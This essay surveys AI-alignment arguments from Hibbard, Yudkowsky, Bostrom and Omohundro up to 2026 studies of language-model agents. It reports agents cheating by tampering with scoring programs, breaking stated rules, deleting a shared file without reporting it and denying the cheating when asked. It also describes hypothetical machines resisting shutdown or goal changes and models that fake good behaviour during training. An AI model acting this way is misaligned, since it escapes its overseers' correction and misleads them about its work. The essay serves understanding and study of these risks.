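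Soares also quoted Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, as saying that a system often pushes the variables missing from its goal to extreme values. Suppose a household robot has ten hours to divide between making tea and watching the baby, and its goal counts only cups of tea. It will spend ten hours on tea and none on the baby. Russell was right to write "often", because the omission does no harm if the missing thing doesn't compete with the goal, as when the baby is at its grandmother's and the robot doesn't need to watch it.

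So the third premise holds only if the machine pursues its written goal very hard and that goal leaves something out. A broom that took the first plan it judged good enough would probably fill the cauldron and stop.

### Why not just tell it in English?

Most people who hear these stories wonder why Mickey can't tell the broom to fill the cauldron without making a mess. The early writers were imagining a seed AI, which starts out small and simple, so its makers would have to give it a goal long before it could follow an instruction like that.

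Early writers expected machines to understand language only very late, along with the rest of general intelligence. In 2010 somebody wrote that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Yudkowsky replied "Well said" and said he would try to remember the line. Matthew Barnett quoted this exchange in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), while reassessing the old worry about overly literal machines in light of GPT-4.

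The remark fits what Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote at greater length, though it was admired as a tagline and isn't a forecast. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, has said that neither of them expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. On the older view, a machine would be nearly powerful enough to take over by the time it understood the phrase "without making a mess".

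By then the machine would already have a goal, and it would use that goal to judge any proposal to change it. Suppose the broom expects a 99.9% chance that the cauldron will be full if Mickey leaves its program alone, and a 20% chance if he rewrites the program to keep the floor dry. The broom gets a higher score by stopping him. Keeping its current goal and staying switched on would help a machine achieve almost any purpose.

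### Hibbard's learned alternative

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had proposed training a machine to recognise what people want, so that nobody would have to write the goal out. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) started from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, such as the law that a robot may not injure a human being. He thought constraining a machine with laws was like building intelligence from the rules of an expert system: "It doesn't work." Laws are ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

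He wanted machines to love people instead, and suggested two steps:

1. Train a fairly simple machine to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Hard-wire the result into a more intelligent machine, so that human happiness reinforces whatever the machine has just done and unhappiness discourages it.

The machine would also learn to predict future happiness, and perhaps health and wealth. Hibbard saw some of the dangers and warned against maximising average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. If three people score 2, 8 and 8, the average is 6, and it rises to 8 when the first one dies. He wanted the machine to value each person, as a mother values each of her children.

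In a book chapter that he circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces, because its network might put them in the same category as smiling people. Hibbard replied by email that anybody who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a person, which would not make such a silly mistake. He added that he had since moved beyond hard-wired recognition. In a second email, headed *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky relied on specific examples without demonstrating a general problem. In his *Reply to AIRisk*, he also objected that Yudkowsky had mistaken reinforcement learning, a general framework, for one kind of neural network.

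In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky tried to show that the problem was general. He told a story, whose source he couldn't trace, about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. A network learned to sort the researchers' photographs perfectly, including ones it had not trained on, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. It had learned to recognise the weather, because all the photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days.

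If pictures are made of nine squares, each black or white, there are 2⁹, or 512, possible pictures and 2⁵¹² ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If a person labels 100 of the pictures, 2⁴¹² ways of sorting them, or about 1 followed by 124 zeros, still agree with every label. The labels don't determine which of these the person had in mind, so the one the machine learns depends on how it generalises. Yudkowsky saw no reason why it should generalise as a person would to something new, such as a molecular smiley face.

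Yudkowsky's second objection would apply even to a perfect recogniser. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work well. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles and manufacture copies. In 2004, Hibbard had revised his proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would refine the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying yes.

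Hibbard was right that counting alone doesn't prove much. The same count applies to children, who mostly learn what a smile is from far fewer than 2⁵¹² corrections, so some ways of generalising must be much better than others. But greater accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem. KataGo was superhuman at Go, yet it lost to a program trained to find its mistakes. A machine that searches for whatever its recogniser scores highest is, in effect, also searching for its recogniser's mistakes.

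The second objection is stronger because it holds even if the machine makes no mistake about smiles. Smiles are a sign of happiness, but a powerful machine can produce smiles without happiness. Hibbard's design gave the machine only outward signs of happiness, so replying that he meant happiness itself would not answer the objection.

In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), Yudkowsky recommended that a machine learn human values in detail and use them as a starting point for further reflection, so he was not arguing for hand-written values over learned ones. He and Hibbard both expected designers to put the goal into a part of the machine made for it, but they disagreed about whether training could put the right goal there.

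### Is a literal machine too stupid to be dangerous?

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Richard Loosemore thought that all these stories about machines taking wishes too literally made no sense. His title refers to a machine that Gary Marcus described in a magazine article. Its programmers tell it to maximise human pleasure, so it puts everybody on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward. Loosemore wrote that most people would doubt the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this as the way to make humanity happy. He couldn't see how a machine that proposed it could be intelligent enough to be unstoppable.

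Loosemore argued that the stories assumed a symbolic AI that reasons by logic, with a separate part that holds its written goals and scores possible states of the world. He thought people also imagined that such a machine would never doubt its conclusions, an assumption he called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He objected that a superintelligence would know its reasoning could go wrong, so if its programmers protested that the dopamine drips were a mistake, it ought to treat their protest as evidence of an error.

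Loosemore preferred a design in which many weak constraints act at once and no single one decides the outcome, much as in a neural network. Suppose the plan to put people on dopamine drips gets +10 because they would report feeling happy. It might then get −1 for each of forty other facts, such as that people refuse the drip, their families object, and no doctor would approve. The total is −30, so the machine drops the plan. Loosemore counted about seven billion people as working general intelligences of this kind, and found none of the logical kind.

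Bensinger had already answered an earlier version of this objection in his September 2013 essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". He agreed that a superintelligence would understand what its makers meant, probably better than they did, but argued that understanding a wish is different from having it as a goal. The machine could predict that its programmers would hate the drips and still carry on, because its goal doesn't include doing what they meant.

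Bensinger argued that programmers who want a seed AI to adopt better values once it is clever enough to work them out must first write that instruction in code that the seed AI can use. They can't ask the superintelligence how to write it, because the superintelligence doesn't exist yet. Code that made a machine care about their true intentions would solve the problem of Friendly AI, but he thought finding it might be as hard as writing the values down directly.

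This is a good reply to the point about infallibility. A machine can doubt all of its beliefs without doubting its goal, because a goal isn't a belief about the world that evidence could correct. The reply also undermines the most hopeful part of Loosemore's paper, his prediction that a badly designed logical machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe. The machine would have no reason to do so unless it already cared what its designers had intended.

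But Bensinger's reply assumes that somebody writes the machine's goal at the start and that this goal stays separate from what the machine later comes to understand. In Loosemore's design, the machine uses the same web of constraints both to understand and to choose. Their underlying disagreement was about the second premise, and neither man had a working general AI to support his view.

Kaj Sotala had written in support of MIRI's position, but in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015) he came to think that Loosemore had a point about how people would build such a machine. They would test it first on ordinary requests, such as putting a red block on a green one or writing a sonnet. A machine that ignored context badly enough to choose the drips would have failed those tests years earlier.

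Sotala separated two claims that he thought MIRI had treated as one. He still accepted that an AI could do great harm merely by being indifferent to something people care about, as builders are to the ants under a new house. But he had become less sure that giving an AI the right values is extremely hard even when people take great care. Programs were starting to pick up complicated concepts as a side effect of learning simple language tasks, so the complexity of human values seemed to him a less frightening obstacle.

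He still thought that values might be harder to learn than most concepts. He described an acquaintance with little emotional empathy who for years believed that people cried deliberately, to win sympathy. This person was still socially successful, even charming. A machine might likewise behave correctly in every test for reasons very different from the ones its makers intended.

### Bostrom on loading values

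Bostrom gave the problem its fullest treatment in *Superintelligence*, where he called it the value-loading problem. He doubted that anyone could write out human values by hand. A programmer who defines happiness as a kind of enjoyment must then define enjoyment, and so on until the definition is written as operations on numbers in the computer's memory. He compared this with vision, which also feels effortless until someone tries to program it. Like Bensinger, he accepted that a superintelligence would know what its makers had meant.

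He therefore looked at ways for a machine to acquire values that nobody had written out:

- Evolution: breed programs and keep those that meet some test. The winners may meet the test in a way that nobody wanted.
- Reward: give the machine a signal when it does well. A clever machine may seize control of the signal.
- Growing up: copy the way children take on values from experience. This probably depends on inborn machinery that nobody knows how to reproduce.
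- Scaffolding: give the machine a simple temporary goal, then replace it once the machine has concepts good enough to express a better one. The machine may defend the temporary goal.
- Value learning: make the machine's goal a description of values that it must find out for itself.

Bostrom explained value learning by imagining a set of values written down and sealed in an envelope. The machine's goal is to carry out whatever is written there. It can't open the envelope, but it can gather evidence about what is probably inside, and its goal never has to change as it learns.

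This would help with the cauldron. Suppose the broom puts the chance that the paper counts a flood as −10 at only 10%. Ten more buckets would add 0.0009 to its expected score for a full cauldron. They would also create a 50% chance of a flood, which lowers its expected score by 10% × 50% × 10, or 0.5. The broom therefore stops pouring, even though nobody has told it that floods are bad.

The hard part is now defining what counts as the contents of the envelope. If the designers define them as whatever the programmers approve of, the machine might do best by altering the programmers. Yudkowsky had given nearly the same example in 2011, of a machine that satisfies its programmers by rewiring their brains. Value learning therefore only relaxes the second premise, since people no longer write the values but still have to write a precise rule for finding them.

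By 2017 Soares thought that most of the critical work was in designing a process for learning goals and connecting it properly to the machine's choices. He explained why learning a goal is riskier than learning facts. If a broom enchanted to fetch water is wrong about where the well is, it comes back without water, so it has a reason to correct its map. But if it has learned a slightly wrong goal, it can achieve that goal fully and have no reason to correct it. The goal could match what people want throughout training and diverge only when the machine meets a situation that training didn't cover.

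## What did language models that follow instructions show about that worry?

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4. People could ask it in plain English how to fill a cauldron, and it would tell them to stop when the cauldron was full, although nobody had written it a rule about floods. Earlier writers had expected a machine to do this only when it was nearly as capable as a person at everything else. Their readers soon argued about whether GPT-4 had refuted the stories about wishes being granted literally.

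The argument is confusing because it involves three things that are easy to mix up:

- Understanding: the machine can work out what people want.
- Stating: somebody has a description of what people want, in a form that others can check and a machine can use. This is the problem of value specification.
- Motivation: what people want is what actually decides the machine's actions.

A good con artist understands what the victim wants and could describe it accurately, but has no intention of providing it.

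### Understanding what people want

In 2020, language models could already predict some of the moral judgements that most people share. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a test of how well models do this, with more than 130,000 short examples about justice, well-being, duties, virtues and everyday morality. In one example, a model might read what somebody did and have to label it as clearly wrong or not. In another, it might read a request and an excuse, and have to label the excuse as reasonable or not.

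In three of the five parts, a model gets credit only if it answers a whole group of related items correctly, so guessing would score about 24% on average. The best model scored 71%, but only 48% on a set that the researchers had picked to be hard for models. Hendrycks and colleagues called the ability "promising but incomplete" and thought developers might use it to steer chatbots. A high score shows only that a model can predict what people would say, so a model that correctly labels breaking a promise as wrong could still break one.

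Nobody in the argument over GPT-4 thought a superintelligence would be bad at predicting what a person would approve of. Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* started much of the dispute, and Yudkowsky wrote in its comments that he had "never since 1996" expected a superintelligence to find this hard. Bostrom and Bensinger had both said the same in older texts, which supports his account.

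But GPT-4 was not a superintelligence. One commenter pointed out that everyone agrees about what Yudkowsky expected of a superintelligence, and that the dispute is about the weaker machines that come first. Bensinger accepted that people could call the expectation about language a "falsified prediction", and said that it had changed some of his and Yudkowsky's views about AI. But he denied that it had mattered much to the case for danger. He thought that if somebody had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that machines would handle language years before superintelligence, Yudkowsky would not have replied that this solved a major part of the problem.

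The most quoted evidence for the prediction is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling the Earth is only modestly harder than understanding English. The remark's author was making a comparison with chess, where computers took a few decades to get from playing legal moves to beating grandmasters, and doubted that getting from English to controlling the Earth would take that long. On this reading, the prediction could still come true. Bostrom had tied adult-level language to general ability more clearly, and GPT-4 is fairly strong evidence against his view, unless its grasp of language fell short of an adult's in some important way.

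Soares recalled predicting in late 2021 or early 2022 that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. He was right, but GPT-3 was more than a year old by then, so the prediction is little evidence of what he expected before language models became good.

### Stating it in a form others can use

Barnett did not claim that MIRI had expected machines to misunderstand people. His argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* was about stating, and it goes roughly like this:

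1. The early writers thought it would be hard to produce an explicit function that scores outcomes about as an ordinary person would.
2. People can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good or bad, and its answers are nearly as sensible as an average person's.
3. Anyone can read those answers, check them and pass them to another program.
4. So this part of the problem is much easier than the early writers had said.

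The third step separates stating people's values from understanding them, since a machine that only understood those values might lie about them or say nothing. Barnett expected later models, which would handle pictures as well as text, to serve as an adequate scoring function, meaning one about as good as a person, and he offered to bet on it. He also said he was not claiming that GPT-4 cared about people.

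One commenter summed up Barnett's answer to the old argument about the complexity of value as a very short program, "call GPT and ask it what's good". Barnett accepted this as a reasonable summary.

A made-up example shows why the program can be so short. Suppose a full description of somebody's values takes a million bits, which is too many to write by hand. If a trained model already contains a thousand different ways of judging outcomes, and one of them is the one people want, picking it out takes only about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Training on text has already put the complexity inside the model, so people only have to pick it out. Another commenter made the general point that a goal's complexity should be measured relative to what the model already knows.

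This is also why it matters that a language model learns such concepts before its developers give it a goal. The makers of a seed AI would have had no such concepts to point to when they wrote its goal.

A critic in the comments was unimpressed by short programs, because a machine could also follow the rule "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good", which is just as short and doesn't make anybody safe. Others replied that the stranger would know nothing about the decision and could never review thousands of decisions a day, while a model built into the system could have the relevant information and handle that many. That seems right, and it makes the model a much more useful adviser than the stranger. But the critic was also right that the value of a short rule for consulting an adviser depends on how good the adviser is.

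Soares thought the hard part of value specification was finding a description that remains good when a powerful machine searches for whatever satisfies it best, not answering ethical questions sensibly. A judge that is reliable on plans picked at random can still fail under such a search. Suppose a machine can choose among a million plans, of which 100 are excellent, and a judge recognises all 100 but also mistakes 500 bad plans for excellent ones. If a person asks the judge about ten random plans, the chance that it gets any of them wrong is about 0.5%. If a machine searches the whole million for plans that the judge calls excellent, it finds 600, and 500 of them are bad.

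Barnett replied that the early writers had illustrated the problem with a flooded workshop and a mother thrown from a burning building, rather than with subtle questions that only a powerful search would raise. Any ordinary adult can see what is wrong in those two examples. Barnett also thought that people could supervise powerful systems well, partly because checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one.

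Both of them have a point. GPT-4 had ordinary judgement, which is enough to rule out the flood. But GPT-4 could not settle whether that judgement is enough for a machine that searches very hard, because nobody was using it that way.

### What early writers had claimed

Barnett and his critics both appealed to MIRI's older writing, and each side could find support there.

Barnett quoted a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". He also quoted an Arbital article about an ideal function that takes a physical description of the whole universe and returns how good it is. According to the article, such a function would probably solve "the whole problem", apparently meaning value identification, and no proposal for one had survived criticism by 2017. In his talk about the broom, Soares drew separate arrows to finding the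 right objective and to making the machine pursue it. So Barnett is right that these writers considered stating the right objective to be a hard, unsolved problem in itself.

He reads the Arbital article too loosely, though. The function it describes has to work from physics and return people's true values in full, while GPT-4 takes a paragraph of English and returns roughly what a sensible person would say. That is far from the ideal, but much more than anybody had in 2017.

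His critics are right that the same writers never thought stating what people want would be enough. Soares already warned in the abstract of his paper that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and not act on them. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda used contraception as an example. People know why natural selection made sex pleasurable, but knowing this doesn't make them want to stop using contraceptives.

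The emphasis has changed. Soares now says that choosing something worth aiming at is less than 20% of the problem, and that most of the rest is aiming a powerful machine at anything at all. Readers of the stories about brooms and wishes would probably not have guessed this. Bensinger acknowledged in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that MIRI should have been more explicit about "inner alignment", the problem of getting a trained system to adopt the goal its makers intended.

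### Being moved by it

Yudkowsky compared progress on understanding to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. They would help a little, but friction in the bearings was never the main obstacle.

Bensinger argued, much as Soares had with the broom and the well, that motivation should be harder than understanding because reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad goals. He added that the kind of mistake that makes a machine wrong about chemistry will probably make it wrong about economics and medicine too, so training that improves any of these tends to improve the rest, but won't make the machine kinder.

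1a3orn, who had scored the foom debate, replied that developers decide what training corrects. If half of a model's training examples reward decent behaviour, a model that behaves badly gets corrected just as surely as one that is wrong about chemistry. Bensinger answered with the example of a machine trained to produce as many diamonds as possible. The machine might happen to acquire a different goal, such as calculating digits of pi, and also work out that its makers want diamonds. It would then make diamonds during training, because that is the best way to be left alone to calculate pi later. Training would not correct the machine's goal, because its behaviour would be what its makers wanted.

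1a3orn was still unconvinced, and asked why training would produce such a roundabout machine. Bensinger's example shows that a machine can behave well in training and still have a bad goal, but not how often that happens. People could find that out only by training models and checking.

Another commenter asked how anybody could tell that GPT-4 was only predicting human preferences and had none of its own. Vojta Kovarik's answer seems the most useful, and it at least turns the dispute into something people can test. He was willing to say that present models care about people's preferences, but asked whether powerful ones would care robustly, meaning that they would have no competing goals and would behave well in new situations, even when pursuing something hard for a long time.

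Yudkowsky also worried that deep learning, which had brought understanding early, made a machine's motivation harder to inspect. He called the success of deep learning a "huge update against alignment success", because nobody can read a goal off billions of numbers. He thought it was slightly good news that language models were at the centre of AI, since English sentences might then play a part in the machine's thinking.

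### Barnett's restatement

About a year later, Barnett wrote that he had been careless with his language in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* and that people had misread him in a predictable way. He restated the main idea without mentioning value identification. Around 2015, he said, many people on LessWrong expected a general AI to follow its written goal exactly, flaws included. Even an English instruction to make as many paperclips as possible would lead it to ignore everything else that people care about. Language models mostly do what the user meant instead.

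This is a better argument than the original because it concerns how models behave, not only the answers they can give when asked. It also describes the old texts fairly, provided one remembers that they were mostly about machines far more powerful than a chatbot. Defenders of MIRI said in 2023 that GPT-4 was still below the level at which the real difficulties begin. That reply is somewhat weaker now that models settle open problems in mathematics and still usually answer the question their user meant.

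In 2024, Barnett also argued with Yudkowsky under the essay about wishes. Barnett thought that a reliable scoring function would make motivation easier, because a machine would then need to care only about one simple thing, the function's output, instead of all of human morality. Yudkowsky replied that the function has to exist physically to be connected to a machine, perhaps as a person who presses a button, and a clever machine may discover that drugging the person works just as well. Barnett again proposed good supervision as the answer. Neither of them had much evidence about how trained systems treat the signals that reward them, but by 2026 there was quite a lot.

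### Insecure code and bad character

An experiment from 2025 is relevant to how trained models acquire their values. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned well-behaved language models on about 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI.

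*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the fine-tuned models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also behaved badly on unrelated prompts. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Betley's team asked GPT-4o a selected set of open questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. The share of clearly malicious answers rose from zero before the fine-tuning to about 20% after it, and some of those answers said that AI should enslave people.

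The controls are the most informative part:

| Fine-tuning examples | Result on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Secure code | No effect |
| Insecure code that the user asks for, for teaching purposes | No effect |
| Insecure code that the assistant slips in unannounced | Broadly bad behaviour |

The insecure code was the same whether or not the user had asked for it, so the code itself can't have been the cause. The two cases differed in the kind of assistant that would write it. A likely explanation is that the model had learned from its original training text that people who sabotage others in one way tend to be unpleasant in other ways. Fine-tuning made sabotage more likely, and the easiest way to do that was to shift the model towards the sort of character who would do it, including that character's other traits. The title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests a different emphasis,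 that narrow fine-tuning "erodes" the good behaviour that earlier training had produced. The two explanations are compatible, though Betley's models still refused most openly harmful requests, which is odd if fine-tuning had simply removed their safety training.

On either explanation, a model's values come in clusters. This is good news for anyone who pictured human values as a long list of items that a machine could get wrong one by one. In June 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that fine-tuning such a model on about 120 examples of good code brought the malicious answers back to zero, so a little training in one area can apparently improve behaviour in many others.

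According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A company that accidentally rewards one kind of dishonesty may therefore get several others as well.

The experiment also separates understanding from motivation more clearly than any argument had. Six thousand pieces of faulty code contain no information about what people value, so GPT-4o's knowledge of human morality was presumably the same after the fine-tuning, even though the model acted on it less.

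*If AIs are trained on human data*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that concepts learned from human text might get mixed into an AI's drives. It warns that this isn't enough, because "caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target". The clusters suggest that the target is wider than it would be if every value had to be right independently. But the clusters are loose, since 20% is far from 100%, and nobody has shown that they would hold together in a machine much more capable than its trainers.

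### Agents that cheat

By 2026 people were using language models as agents, which carry out long tasks with real tools, so researchers could study what the models do as well as what they say. In December the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of safety tests. One of its tests covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios.

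Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
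|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These scenarios come from one company, and another set might rank the models differently, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss as noise. It probably doesn't reflect a difference in understanding either, since Gemini 3.8 Flash could surely explain why tampering with a scoring program is wrong.

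Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five language models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five cheated unprompted and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. A second language model read each run, including the tested model's written reasoning, and flagged violations. Because this monitor may miss some, AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

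### Literal obedience or disregard?

Some of these cases resemble the genie story, in that somebody asks for a high score and gets one, but not in the way they wanted. In one of Gray Swan's tests, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent did what was asked, much as the broom did when it fetched water. But it may equally have been careless, as a hurried employee might be, and failed to check who needed the file.

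Other cases don't fit the worry about a literal genie at all, because the models understood their instructions and disregarded part of them. In AISI's tests the rules were written down. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions that it treated as acceptable. A literal genie would have been safer here, because it would have kept to the letter of the rules.

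Some cases could be either literal obedience or disregard for what the user wants. NIST, the American standards institute, found agents that solved test problems with information the designers had not meant them to have, such as material about the solution. An agent might reasonably think it was allowed to use this information unless somebody had said otherwise. Researchers can tell the two apart by stating the rule explicitly and seeing whether the behaviour stops, or by asking the model separately whether the user would approve. If it answers no but does the thing anyway, the cause isn't a failure to understand what the user wants.

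The old argument still applies to training. When a company uses reinforcement learning, the scoring rule takes the place of the wish, and training follows it literally. Suppose a model gets one point whenever its program passes a set of tests. Honest work gets the point 40% of the time, and editing the tests gets it 90% of the time. If the scoring doesn't catch the edits, training makes them more common, so the model develops a habit of cheating even if it understands quite well what the company wanted.

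So Soares and Yudkowsky were right to worry about scoring rules that leave something out. Bensinger's point about reality "biting back" needs a small addition, because training does penalize bad conduct, as 1a3orn said, but only conduct that the scoring can detect. When the scoring is poor, training pushes models toward bad conduct. The gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon, two models from the same company, suggests that developers can do a great deal about this. Gray Swan's results can't show whether the best models have lost the tendency to cheat or have learned when cheating isn't rewarded.

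### What early language changed

The prediction about the order in which abilities would arrive was wrong. Machines could use language years before any could overpower people, so people didn't have to fix a goal before the machine could understand it. They can explain what they want, watch what the model does, and train it again, and they could do this even with the models that cheated.

In 2023 Bensinger asked for concrete ways that good language ability would help. A commenter suggested making systems "think out loud" in text that people can read. AISI's monitor works in much this way, with one language model reading another's reasoning. This is how researchers know that GPT-5.6 Sol had noticed the rules. Bensinger doubted that such ideas would solve a major part of the problem, and so far he has been right about that too, because reading the model's reasoning revealed the cheating but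 didn't stop it.

His older claim, that a machine can know what people want and not act on it, has held up better than the stories that went with it. In 2013 the claim was about a superintelligence that nobody could examine, but now anyone can check it against models that state a rule and then break it. Those models are mostly helpful, and the best of them rarely cheat, which the early writers would not have expected from systems that people train without understanding how they work inside. But the models behave well because of how companies trained them, and a better understanding of what people want would not guarantee that they keep doing so.

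## Did the argument about relentless goal-seeking depend on a goal written into the machine?

A machine that knows what people want but ignores it would do little harm unless it had strong aims of its own. Early writers on AI risk expected such a machine to have them. They thought almost any goal, pursued cleverly enough, would give a machine reasons to stay switched on and to take things that belong to people.

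Bostrom put the argument into its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), as two theses:

- Orthogonality: intelligence and final goals can vary independently. In principle, almost any degree of intelligence could go with almost any final goal.
- Instrumental convergence: some intermediate goals make success more likely for many different final goals, in many different situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

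A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an "instrumental" goal is a means to it. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Perhaps the man is irrational, but he could still be very good at planning, for example when scheduling his dental appointments for Tuesdays.

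Neither thesis mentions a programmer, but the argument could still depend on one. This is easier to check in an older version of the argument, which derives the intermediate goals step by step.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, posted *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) online and presented it in March 2008 at the first conference on artificial general intelligence. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he didn't care whether a system was made of neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. It only had to choose actions that it expected to achieve some goal. His example was a robot that wants to win chess games:

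1. The robot can change its own software. A better search method would help in every later game, so it has a reason to improve itself.
2. A careless change could alter its goal, which would spoil every later game. So it has a reason to study itself first and work out exactly what its goal is. Its makers may have left the goal implicit, buried somewhere in a complicated algorithm.
3. If it has several goals, it must weigh them against one another. Inconsistent weights would waste its resources, so it has a reason to make them consistent, and it ends up with an explicit utility function.
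4. It protects this function, because a version of itself that wanted something else would win fewer games.
5. It wins no games while unplugged, so it tries to stop people from unplugging it.
6. Computing power and money would help it win, so it tries to get more of both, and nothing in its goal counts against stealing them.

The third step relies on a theorem from the 1940s. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One condition is that the preferences don't run in a circle. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who will pay $100 to move somewhere they like better, will be back where they started after three moves and $300 poorer. Omohundro thought that competition pushes people and companies towards consistency,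 because rivals exploit their mistakes. He thought a self-improving machine would look for such mistakes in advance and remove them.

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro extended the robot example. The robot breaks into computers, robs banks to pay for chess tutors, and kills a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as a defeated military system that accepts a partial change to its goals to avoid being destroyed. Bostrom agreed with the underlying idea but disliked the word "drive". He gave the example of tax returns, which most people file to avoid trouble and nobody has a drive to file.

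### Does anybody have to write the goal?

In Omohundro's argument, the machine works out its utility function for itself. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique on LessWrong, called this step a key assumption. It also pointed out that Omohundro had cited people who want to improve themselves as evidence for his thesis, so the many people who don't want to should count as evidence against it.

The theorem supports the argument less than it seems to, because it implies only that a consistent agent acts as if it had some utility function, and it puts no limit on what that function is about. A machine that wants to win its current chess game and then do nothing is consistent. In a made-up example, one chess robot has a 50% chance of being unplugged before it starts playing, and disabling the switch would take the time of 100 games. A second robot has a one in 1,000 chance of being unplugged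 during its game, and tampering with the switch would distract it from playing.

| Goal | Expected wins if it leaves the switch alone | Expected wins if it disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Win as many as possible of the next 10,000 games (it wins them all if left running) | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Win this game (a 90% chance if undisturbed, 85% if distracted) | 0.899 | 0.85 |

Only the first robot should touch the switch. The difference comes from how far into the future each robot's goal reaches, and the calculation is the same whether somebody typed the goal in or the robot learned it in training. Bostrom included this condition when he derived self-preservation for agents whose final goals extend some way into the future.

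The orthogonality thesis assumes even less, since Bostrom allowed for minds so alien that they have nothing like beliefs or desires. But the thesis is about which minds are possible, and a possible mind is not much of a threat unless somebody is likely to build it. The old assumption that a mind would be designed did affect how likely that seemed. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand, or calculates digits of pi, than one with human-like values. That is true if somebody has to write the goal in code, because a program for pi takes a few lines and nobody had worked out how to specify human values. It is closer to the reverse for a network trained on human writing, because the network learns something like human values from the text, and getting it to pursue nothing except pi would be hard.

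### Tool or agent?

One objection is that a program's goal makes sense only within the choices its makers gave it. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argued that a chess program searches through chess moves, so no amount of computing power would lead it to consider anything in the outside world. This is correct about ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro had assumed a robot that can predict the effects of its actions in the world. The objection also does not show that a system is safe if it can type any command into a computer with an internet connection.

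Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked why anyone would build such a robot. People kept asking GiveWell to assess Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) he explained why he wouldn't recommend it. One of his main complaints was that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would score best on some measure. A tool then describes that action to the user, while an agent carries it out.

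Google Maps is a tool in this sense. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. No utility function drives it, although one could be fitted to the behaviour of anything, and nothing in it would lead it to trick anybody. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software could run this way, and that general AI probably could too. He objected that the institute had "simply assumed" a central utility function, and that Omohundro's paper also assumed an agent.

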